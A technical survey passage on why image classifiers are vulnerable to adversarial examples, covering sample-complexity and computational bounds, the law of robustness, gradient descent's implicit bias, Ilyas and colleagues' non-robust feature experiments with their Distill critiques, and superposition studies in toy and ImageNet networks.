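$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}.$$

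Here $d$ is the number of values in each input, and the length of $\theta$ means that its entries have a typical size of 1. The learner knows the form of the distribution but not $\theta$. A simple method is to multiply each training input by its label and use the average of these products as the weights of a linear classifier.

Suppose $d$ is 10,000, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or $-1$, and $\sigma$ is 5. With a single training example, each weight is the correct value plus noise of size 5, so most of the weight vector is noise. The classifier is still over 99.9% accurate because the errors in the weights largely cancel. On a new input, the output favours the correct class by 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550.

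The noise in the weights doesn't cancel under attack. As in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker shifts the output by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise raises that sum from 10,000 to about 40,700. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the shift is about 20,300, enough to reverse nearly every answer. Averaging ten training examples reduces the noise in each weight to about 1.6, so the same attack shifts the output by only about 7,500, and the classifier gets 99.6% of attacked inputs right.

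Schmidt and colleagues show that the gap grows with dimension. If $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, one example is always enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. For robustness against a fixed max-norm budget $\epsilon$, the simple method needs about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a constant. They also prove that no method can do much better, since at the largest noise level in that range, any learning algorithm with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples does hardly better than guessing under attack. The proof uses a single perturbation for each class, regardless of the classifier, so these adversarial examples also transfer between classifiers.

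How much extra training data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. When every input value is either 1 or $-1$, a linear classifier still needs many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two removes the attack and needs no extra data. MNIST digits are almost entirely black or white, so robustness on MNIST is a poor guide to robustness on photographs. Adding a rounding step to an ordinary network made it nearly as robust on MNIST as the best published models against perturbations of up to 0.1.

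Schmidt and colleagues trained a large network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 images. Under attack, it classified the training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of the test images right, compared with about 87% when the test images were unaltered. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack shows overfitting, which more data usually reduces. The result is consistent with a shortage of data but does not prove it, because a different training method might generalise better from the same images.

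The additional data need not have labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into two parts, one for ordinary accuracy and one for whether the prediction stays the same when an attacker perturbs the input. Only the first requires labels, so training can use unlabelled images to reduce the second. A training method based on this idea improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Extra data can also help ordinary models more than robust ones. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the gap in generalisation between them.

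### Whether robust learning takes too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that data is the main obstacle. They consider a learner that chooses from a finite list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. It tests each candidate against every perturbation of every training example and keeps the one with the fewest failures. The chance that a bad candidate passes by luck falls exponentially with the number of examples, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. The hard problem of Schmidt and colleagues amounts to a list of about $2^d$ candidates, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough. Bubeck and colleagues extend the argument to continuous families, including classes of images that a neural network of limited size can generate.

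Testing $2^d$ candidates one by one is impossible for any realistic $d$, however, so a learner can have enough data and still be unable to use it. To show that this can happen, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task and analysed it in the statistical query model. An algorithm in this model never sees individual examples. It may ask for the average of any function $\psi$ over the data and receives

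$$\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(x,y)\big] + \xi, \qquad |\xi| \le \tau,$$

where $\xi$ is an error of at most $\tau$. Most standard learning algorithms fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, because each step depends on an average over examples.

In most directions, both classes of the constructed task look like the same normal distribution. They are widely separated only within a hidden subspace, and even there each class matches many moments of a normal distribution (the averages of its values, their squares and so on). Averages over the data therefore provide almost no information about where the subspace lies. A simple linear classifier can be learned quickly but isn't robust. With unlimited computing time, a learner could find a highly robust classifier from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the dimension $d$. A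 statistical query algorithm, which learns only from approximate averages over the data distribution, would need exponentially many queries to achieve even slight robustness. This holds even if $\tau$, the error allowed in each average, is exponentially small.

The proof shows that robust learning can require much more computation than ordinary learning. This result does not extend to photographs, because Bubeck and colleagues designed the distributions to hide the useful directions from methods that rely on averages. The proof also does not cover methods that compare individual examples, such as labelling an input by its nearest neighbour in the training set, though Bubeck and colleagues believe these would fail too. The partial success of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 suggests that robust learning on photographs is not computationally infeasible, though full robustness could still be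 hard to achieve.

### How large a robust model has to be

Another obstacle is the size of the model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness with the Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

A model's Lipschitz constant, $L$, is the steepest slope of its output anywhere in the input space. If the model gives an image an output of 1 and the label changes when the output reaches 0, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below $1/L$ can change that label. A smaller constant therefore guarantees robustness to larger perturbations.

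Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the dimension of the inputs and $p$ the number of parameters (weights) in the model. The law of robustness holds that a model that fits noisy labels must satisfy

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol hides constants and logarithmic factors. With about as many parameters as examples, a model can fit the labels, but its output has to be steep somewhere. Fitting them with a constant near 1 takes about $d$ times as many.

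The proof starts with one fixed function $f$ and labels assigned at random. In high dimension $d$, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it cannot often reach both 1 and $-1$. The probability that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family of $N$ such functions has at most $N$ times that chance of containing one that fits. A model with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like a family with $\log N \approx p$, so a good fit is likely only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law $L \gtrsim \sqrt{nd/p}$.

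CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is 153.6 million. If we ignore the hidden factors and scale the images to a typical length of 1, a model with 50,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55. The minimum falls to 3.9 with 10 million parameters and reaches 1 only with 153.6 million.

The law rests on three assumptions:

- The model's output depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters are not enormous (their size is at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$).
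- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its average: the probability of a deviation of $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$ for some constant $c$. A mixture of such distributions is also allowed.
- The labels contain noise that the inputs cannot predict, and the model's training error is lower than the noise level, so it has memorised some of the noise.

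Deep networks satisfy the first assumption if their weights stay moderate, which makes this result broader than the others in this part of the theory. The second assumption is harder to defend for photographs. Normal distributions and evenly filled spheres satisfy it, as do some curved surfaces of lower dimension. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for real images if $d$ is replaced with an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 30, $nd$ would fall to 1.5 million, and many small networks have more parameters than that.

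"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, and describes the comparison as "highly speculative". In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If MNIST's effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters, which is much closer to the experimental results than the old rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, the paper suggests that a robust model may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. But one estimate cited in the paper puts ImageNet's effective dimension at only about 40. With 14 million images, the requirement would then be about 560 million parameters. Robust networks had already reached that size, so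 the law can't be used to determine whether the ImageNet networks were too small.

A high Lipschitz constant means that the output is steep somewhere, but not necessarily near most images. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit noisy data with an extremely small average squared slope, so it could have few adversarial examples despite a large constant. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the model fits the noise, and they cite experiments in which stopping early improved robustness. Training a large robust network and compressing it into a smaller one does little to avoid the law's limit, because the smaller network gains at most a logarithmic factor.

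Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops isoperimetry, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that the resulting minimum for general bounded data is only of order $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10 that is about 1.004, which would hardly constrain a network of any size, so the original law depends heavily on isoperimetry. *Does Order Matter* also describes an extension from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a related law for classifiers, in which combining low training error with stable, confident predictions again requires on the order of $nd$ parameters. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another, among other cases. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary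 weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open because their proof requires a limit on the size of the weights.

### Why gradient descent can miss a robust network

A large model makes robustness possible but does not guarantee it. Many settings of the weights may fit the training data equally well, and the training algorithm determines which one the network ends up with. Researchers call the algorithm's tendency to favor some settings over others implicit bias.

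Most proofs about it study gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For two-layer ReLU networks and the usual classification losses, earlier work had shown where gradient flow leads once the network classifies every training example correctly. The direction of the weights $\theta$ approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i.$$

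For a linear classifier without a bias term, the solution puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, so training favours robustness. In a network with a hidden layer, keeping the weights small is no longer equivalent to keeping the boundary far from the examples.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that training can produce a non-robust network even when a robust one exists. The paper considers $m$ training examples of length $\sqrt{d}$ that are nearly orthogonal to one another. A robust two-layer network for such data has one hidden unit per example, which responds only to that example. Changing this network's predicted label takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d}$, comparable to the distance between examples. If both classes are well represented, gradient flow instead converges to two-layer networks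 that a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ can fool. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for one of the classes, works on every training example and on every such network that gradient flow might reach.

A linear classifier shows why. Suppose that the data form $k$ tight clusters with orthogonal centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, each of length $\sqrt{d}$ and with its own label $y_j$. The weights

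$$w = \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\mu_j$$

give the correct output of 1 or $-1$ at every centre. But $w$ has length $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/k}$ brings the output to zero. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, the centres are 141 apart and the classifier fails at a distance of 10. A network with a separate unit for each cluster can withstand perturbations of nearly 50. The linear classifier is fragile because it responds to all 100 directions at every input, so the attacker can make a small change in each and add up their effects.

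The proof by Vardi and colleagues covers only attacks on training examples, and it allows no more than about $d/3$ examples, even if they are exactly orthogonal. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that limit is about 1,024, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In their experiments, however, the same perturbation still changed almost every label when the dataset was much larger than the input dimension.

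Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by assuming that the data come from $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centres. There can be many more examples than dimensions, as long as there are few enough clusters. They proved that gradient flow leads to networks that classify new examples correctly but fail under a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, even though a network exists that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$. The result holds for any width, so adding parameters, the remedy implied by the law of robustness, doesn't prevent the failure. If the clusters are tight, labelling each input by its nearest training example is both accurate and robust, so the data don't make the failure inevitable either.

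In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent through training, again in a two-layer network with clustered data. Starting from small random weights, each hidden unit comes to represent a weighted average of cluster centres instead of a single centre. They also proved that if the training labels identify the cluster and not just the class, the network learns the centres separately and becomes as robust as the data allow. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks also learned averaged features, and more detailed labels improved robustness. These experiments bring the argument closer to real images, although the proof still depends on orthogonal clusters.

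Changing the network can also reverse the bias. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version. The hidden units then tend to learn individual cluster centres, and gradient flow finds a more robust network. On clustered data, the vulnerability therefore comes from a particular combination of network and training method, which supports the fourth possibility on Bubeck and colleagues' list.

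Even where the bias favours robustness, training may take too long to produce a robust classifier. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two hidden units and two training examples, at $-1$ and $1$ on a line. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, the most robust position. The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant set by the initial weights, while its denominator grows as the logarithm of the number of steps $t$. Its distance from 0 therefore shrinks as $1/\ln t$, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since the same slow process could occur in a small part of one, but their proof covers only this network of four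 trainable parameters.

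## Experiments that change the training data

Tsipras and colleagues proved their accuracy-robustness theorem for artificial data in which many weak patterns predict the label and a small perturbation can reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues looked for such patterns in photographs. They changed the training images, trained networks on them in the ordinary way, and measured how well the networks classified the original test images.

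They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0.$$

It is robust if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

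A useful non-robust feature predicts the label in unaltered images, but a small adversarial change to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so it does not favour the shape of a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

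### Images rebuilt from robust features

The first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the training set. Ilyas and colleagues began with an adversarially trained network and took the values in its second-to-last layer, $g(x)$, from which the last layer computes the label. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to minimise

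$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The rebuilt image $x_r$ kept the label of $x$. The robust network represents $x_r$ much as it represents $x$, and anything left from the random starting image should be unrelated to the label. A new network was then trained on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images with standard training, without adversarial examples.

| Training method and images | Unaltered test images | L2 attack, 0.25 | L2 attack, 0.5 |
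|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the images from the robust network produced a partly robust classifier. In the control (last row), training on images rebuilt with an ordinary network gave almost no robustness, so rebuilding alone does not explain the gain. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the images probably did not simply encode the first network's weights.

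Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. They measured robust accuracy of 18.9% under an L2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original figure, and 12.4% under a max-norm budget of 4/255, which permits an L2 change of up to 0.87. Under the L2 attack, robust accuracy was 19.5% when they randomly flipped and cropped the training images and 8.2% when they did not. Changing the data can therefore make ordinary training more robust, but robustness also depends on how the network is trained.

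### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, used PGD to perturb each training image towards a wrong class, and relabelled the image as that class. On CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5, equivalent to a change of about 2.3 of the 256 brightness levels in every pixel value. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

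One version used a target class chosen at random. The other always used the next class in the list, so every bird picture was labelled "cat" and every cat picture was labelled "deer".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

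To a person, the training set in the next-class version is entirely mislabelled. Someone who learned from the visible shapes would call every cat a deer and score close to zero on the test, below the 10% expected from guessing. Only the perturbations connect the labels to the right classes. The perturbation that made the first network classify a picture of a bird as a cat must therefore contain something that also occurs in real photographs of cats. If it had exploited only a quirk of the first network, training on it would not have helped the second network classify clean photographs.

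Ilyas and colleagues also tested the new network against the shifted labels, which count "deer" as the correct answer for a cat. It scored 16.2%, so it had mostly followed the perturbations rather than the visible content. The result reversed when they built the training set with an adversarially trained network, whose predictions such small perturbations rarely change. The network trained on this set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. They also ruled out overfitting to a much-used test set by testing on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, where accuracy was 55% for the random version and 44% for the next-class version.

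### How a predictive feature can be fragile

Ilyas and colleagues explain the fragility with a model of two normally distributed classes, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier weights the inputs by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it relies heavily on any input that varies little within a class, even if the two classes have similar means for that input.

Suppose the first input has a mean of 1 for the positive class and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The first predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time and the second almost always, so the classifier gives them weights of 4 and 250. An attacker who shifts the second input by 0.2 makes the classifier wrong on nearly every example. A classifier that used only the first input would still be right 94.5% of the time if an attacker shifted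 that input by 0.2.

For small L2 budgets and a slightly simplified attack, they prove that adversarial training replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ is zero when there is no attack. The effect is to treat every input as more variable than it is. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the weights in the example become about 2.3 and 0.9. Accuracy without an attack falls to 98%, but accuracy under the attack rises to 95%.

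Boundary tilting also makes a classifier fragile along directions of low variance, but in Tanay and Griffin's account those directions need not carry any information about the class. Tilting may still occur, but it cannot explain the result of the wrong-label experiment, because perturbations along uninformative directions could not have taught a new network to recognise clean photographs.

### Did visible features leak into the perturbations?

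In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the wrong-label result, though both had been sceptical at first.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random labels are unrelated to this feature, but perturbing each image towards its new label creates a correlation of 0.1, which a network could learn. If the labels are swapped instead, the correlation starts at $-1$ and the perturbation only raises it to $-0.9$, so the feature still points to the wrong class.

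Goh measured the leakage on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on clean test images was 23.5% after training on the random version and 6.8% after training on the next-class version, compared with 10% for guessing. Robust features therefore explain some of the random version's success, and nonlinear features might reveal more leakage. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result; the published CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) He found no leakage in the next-class version, so it is the better evidence for non-robust features even though its accuracy is lower.

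Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, using another model's errors as the labels, and the network still generalised to the original test set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain that if a model mistakes a horse on a green background for a frog, the next network learns from that error that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. They think the same process occurs in their own experiment. That seems right, but it means that the evidence for imperceptible features comes from the small perturbation budget combined with labels that contradict the visible content, not from learning from wrong labels alone.

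### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples without useful features. Besides the target network $f$, he trained ten more networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ of the same design from different random starting weights. He then searched within the budget for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

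The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong class $t$, and the second keeps the other ten predicting the true class $y$. A pattern that all the networks associate with $t$ would raise the second term, so the search avoids it.

The attack still fooled the target network on about 99% of CIFAR-10 images. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with PGD and with his own perturbations. The table also shows how often each attack made another newly trained network predict the target class.

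| Perturbations | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on true labels after training on them | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 norm 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 norm 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on his perturbations learned nothing from them and instead associated the visible content with the wrong labels. Nearly every image therefore has a nearby adversarial example that contains no signal another network can learn from. The max-norm PGD result also qualifies the original finding, since the new network relied on the visible content more often than on the perturbations, and which of the two it relies on more depends on the attack.

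Nakkiran also built a task whose data have no fragile directions. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands max-norm perturbations of up to 0.9, with pixel values from $-1$ to 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The fragility came from memorising wrong labels, which is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's argument that fitting noise makes a model's output change sharply with its input.

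Engstrom and colleagues replied that they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that correcting flaws such as overfitting will therefore not remove adversarial examples as long as networks rely on fragile but predictive patterns. The experiments support this narrower claim. Standard attacks on photographs produce perturbations with real predictive signal, while Nakkiran's search finds others, within the same size limit, that have none. Neither result shows how much fragility would remain if a network stopped using non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues also note that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and that networks learned nothing from training on them, as one would expect if shared features cause transfer.

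### What the features look like

A feature can meet the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature even though its fragile part predicts nothing. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs one by combining a robust feature with a useless one. For example, let $x_1$ be close to the label, 1 or $-1$, and let $x_2$ be unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature $x_1 + 20x_2$ predicts the label well, but shifting $x_2$ by 0.1 changes the feature by 2, enough to reverse its sign. Such combinations cannot explain the next-class result, because the perturbations would change only the useless part, and the new network would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label.

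Goh's other construction is closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. For a linear feature with weights $a$ and an L2 budget $\epsilon$, the correlation that survives an attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sigma_a},$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ across images. Goh split CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs into their main directions of variation. The directions made up of fine detail were both less useful and less robust than the others, and no single direction was strongly predictive but fragile. Adding many fragile directions together, each with the sign that matched the label, produced a feature that was both. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model combine in the same way.

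Frequency describes fine detail more precisely. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies make up edges and fine texture. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) separates the two by applying the transform, splitting the result at a chosen radius and converting each part back into an image. It argues that convolutional networks exploit the high-frequency part, and that this is partly why their successes and failures seem unintuitive to people.

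Networks can classify many photographs correctly from high frequencies alone. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs after an extreme filter had removed the lower frequencies. The filtered pictures look plain grey to a person, but the networks still classified 50% of them correctly among 1,000 classes. The remaining patterns occur naturally in photographs, so this is evidence that imperceptible predictive features exist without an attack to create them.

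Blurring or compressing images does not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues tested networks by adding one wave pattern at a time to every test image. An ordinary network withstood low-frequency patterns but made many errors on middle- and high-frequency ones. Adversarial training made the network more robust to middle and high frequencies but less robust to low ones. On images with artificial fog, which is mostly a low-frequency change, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. Making a network less sensitive to fine detail can therefore leave it more dependent on patterns that other changes disrupt. Sandoval-Segura (2022) also notes in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* that defences based on compression or reduced precision have worked against attackers who did not know about them but failed against those who did.

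### Whether the features are useful beyond classification

In these experiments, a feature counts as useful if it helps a network predict labels. Li and colleagues argue that this test is too weak. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in training images so that a network learns to associate it with a class. In their view, a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

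They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) using supervised networks, which are trained on labels. They then trained networks on these images using three methods that need no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion training, it learns to remove added noise. To measure what each network had learned, they fitted a linear classifier to its internal vectors and divided the classifier's test accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images.

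On CIFAR-10, models trained on the robust images kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every method, including supervised training, while those trained on the non-robust images kept as little as 31%. On Tiny ImageNet, models trained on the robust images kept 88% under supervised training and 86% under diffusion training, compared with 65% and 14% for the non-robust images.

Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features of CIFAR-10 images from networks trained by the other three methods. The table shows the test accuracy of new networks trained on each set, where guessing would give 10%.

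| Source of the non-robust features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked-image network | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion network | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Each set worked best with the method that produced it, although the masked-image features were almost as useful for contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

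The comparison with a backdoor is misleading in one respect, because a planted pattern is absent from ordinary photographs, whereas the features in the wrong-label experiment helped networks classify them, including the new ones in CIFAR-10.1. A pattern can predict a label and still be of little use for filling in patches or removing noise. The results therefore narrow, but don't refute, the claim that non-robust features predict labels. Two networks trained on the same photographs may rely on different fragile patterns if their training objectives differ. CLIP learned from captions instead of a fixed list of classes, so the patterns that fool a supervised classifier may not fool a VLM built on CLIP.

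## Experiments on how networks store features

The wrong-label experiments of Ilyas and colleagues show that photographs contain predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, but they do not examine the network's internal workings. Other studies do, and their main hypothesis is that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. In these studies, a feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as fur or a wheel. Ilyas and colleagues used the word more broadly, for any function of the image.

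### Superposition and interference

The output of a layer with $m$ units is a vector $h$ of $m$ numbers. Suppose that each feature $i$ has its own direction $v_i$, of length one, and that an image activates it with strength $a_i$. Then

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

At most $m$ directions can be perpendicular to one another. If a network stores more than $m$ features, some of the directions must overlap, and the features are said to be in superposition. A later layer can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto its direction, which gives

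$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The second term is interference, the unwanted contribution of other active features.

Superposition is useful only if the network can still recover the features, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its definition. The paper's smallest example stores two features in one number, one as positive values and the other as negative values, an arrangement called antipodal because the features point in opposite directions. A ReLU readout recovers both features except when they are active together, so its error approaches zero as the features become rarer. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

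An attacker can exploit many small overlaps at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05. An ordinary image activates only a few of them. If five are active at strength 1, they add 0.25 to the target's reading, which a network can remove by subtracting 0.3 and setting negative results to zero. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.1, pushing the target alone moves its reading by only 0.1, which the same subtraction removes. But pushing the other 100 features moves it by $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, which is more than the network subtracts.

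The advantage of pushing other features depends on the norm. If 0.1 is instead the total L2 length of the change, the attacker can push each of the 100 features by only 0.01, which moves the target by 0.05, half as far as a direct push would. The best mixture of the two moves it by 0.112. Tighter packing restores the advantage even under an L2 limit. When 100 directions of length one share 20 dimensions, each direction's squared overlaps with the other 99 add up to at least 4 on average, so pushing the other features typically moves the target twice as far as pushing it directly.

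As in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, many small contributions add up. Superposition offers a possible explanation for where these contributions come from. But the example assumes that the attacker can push features one by one. A representation-space attack can do this because it changes the internal vectors directly, whereas an attacker who can only change pixels can affect the features only through all the earlier layers.

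### Changing superposition in small networks

Gorton and Lewis tested the hypothesis on toy networks of a kind that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. The input is a list of 100 feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses it to 20 numbers and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The column's length is close to one if the network has learned the feature and close to zero if it hasn't. The sum of all the squared weights is therefore roughly the number of stored features. Dividing this sum by 20 gives the number of features per dimension, and any value above one means superposition.

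Experimenters can control how many features a network stores by changing how often each feature is active in the data. When features are rarely active, they seldom interfere with each other, and the network learns to store more of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which the probability that a feature was active ranged from 0.1 to 1. They then attacked each network with a one-step L2 perturbation a tenth as long as the average input, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became compared with a network without superposition. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable. With an older attack, designed by Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

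The one exception was a part of the range where the networks stored their features in antipodal pairs. There, the number of features per dimension levelled off but vulnerability fell. Vulnerability therefore seems to depend on how the feature directions are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

Making features rarer also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested, so the experiment does not vary superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make their result an underestimate, because fewer active features leave fewer active ReLU units for an attack to pass through. Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on the same data. It used adversarial training for 150,000 steps, with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs. The adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the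 pair whose overlaps they compared in detail, adversarial training roughly halved the average overlap between different features.

The second experiment shows that training for robustness reduces superposition. This is weaker evidence that superposition causes fragility, because adversarial training could remove fragility in some other way and reduce superposition as a side effect. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. They suggest that some arrangements of features are safer than others, but a separate cause of robustness would produce the same result.

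### Indirect evidence from ImageNet classifiers

Gorton and Lewis could not directly count the features in a real image classifier, because nobody knows the full list. They also could not manipulate superposition in a real network, so they tested only how robustness affects superposition. They used a sparse autoencoder to estimate superposition in an ordinary ImageNet classifier and in others that another group had adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5.

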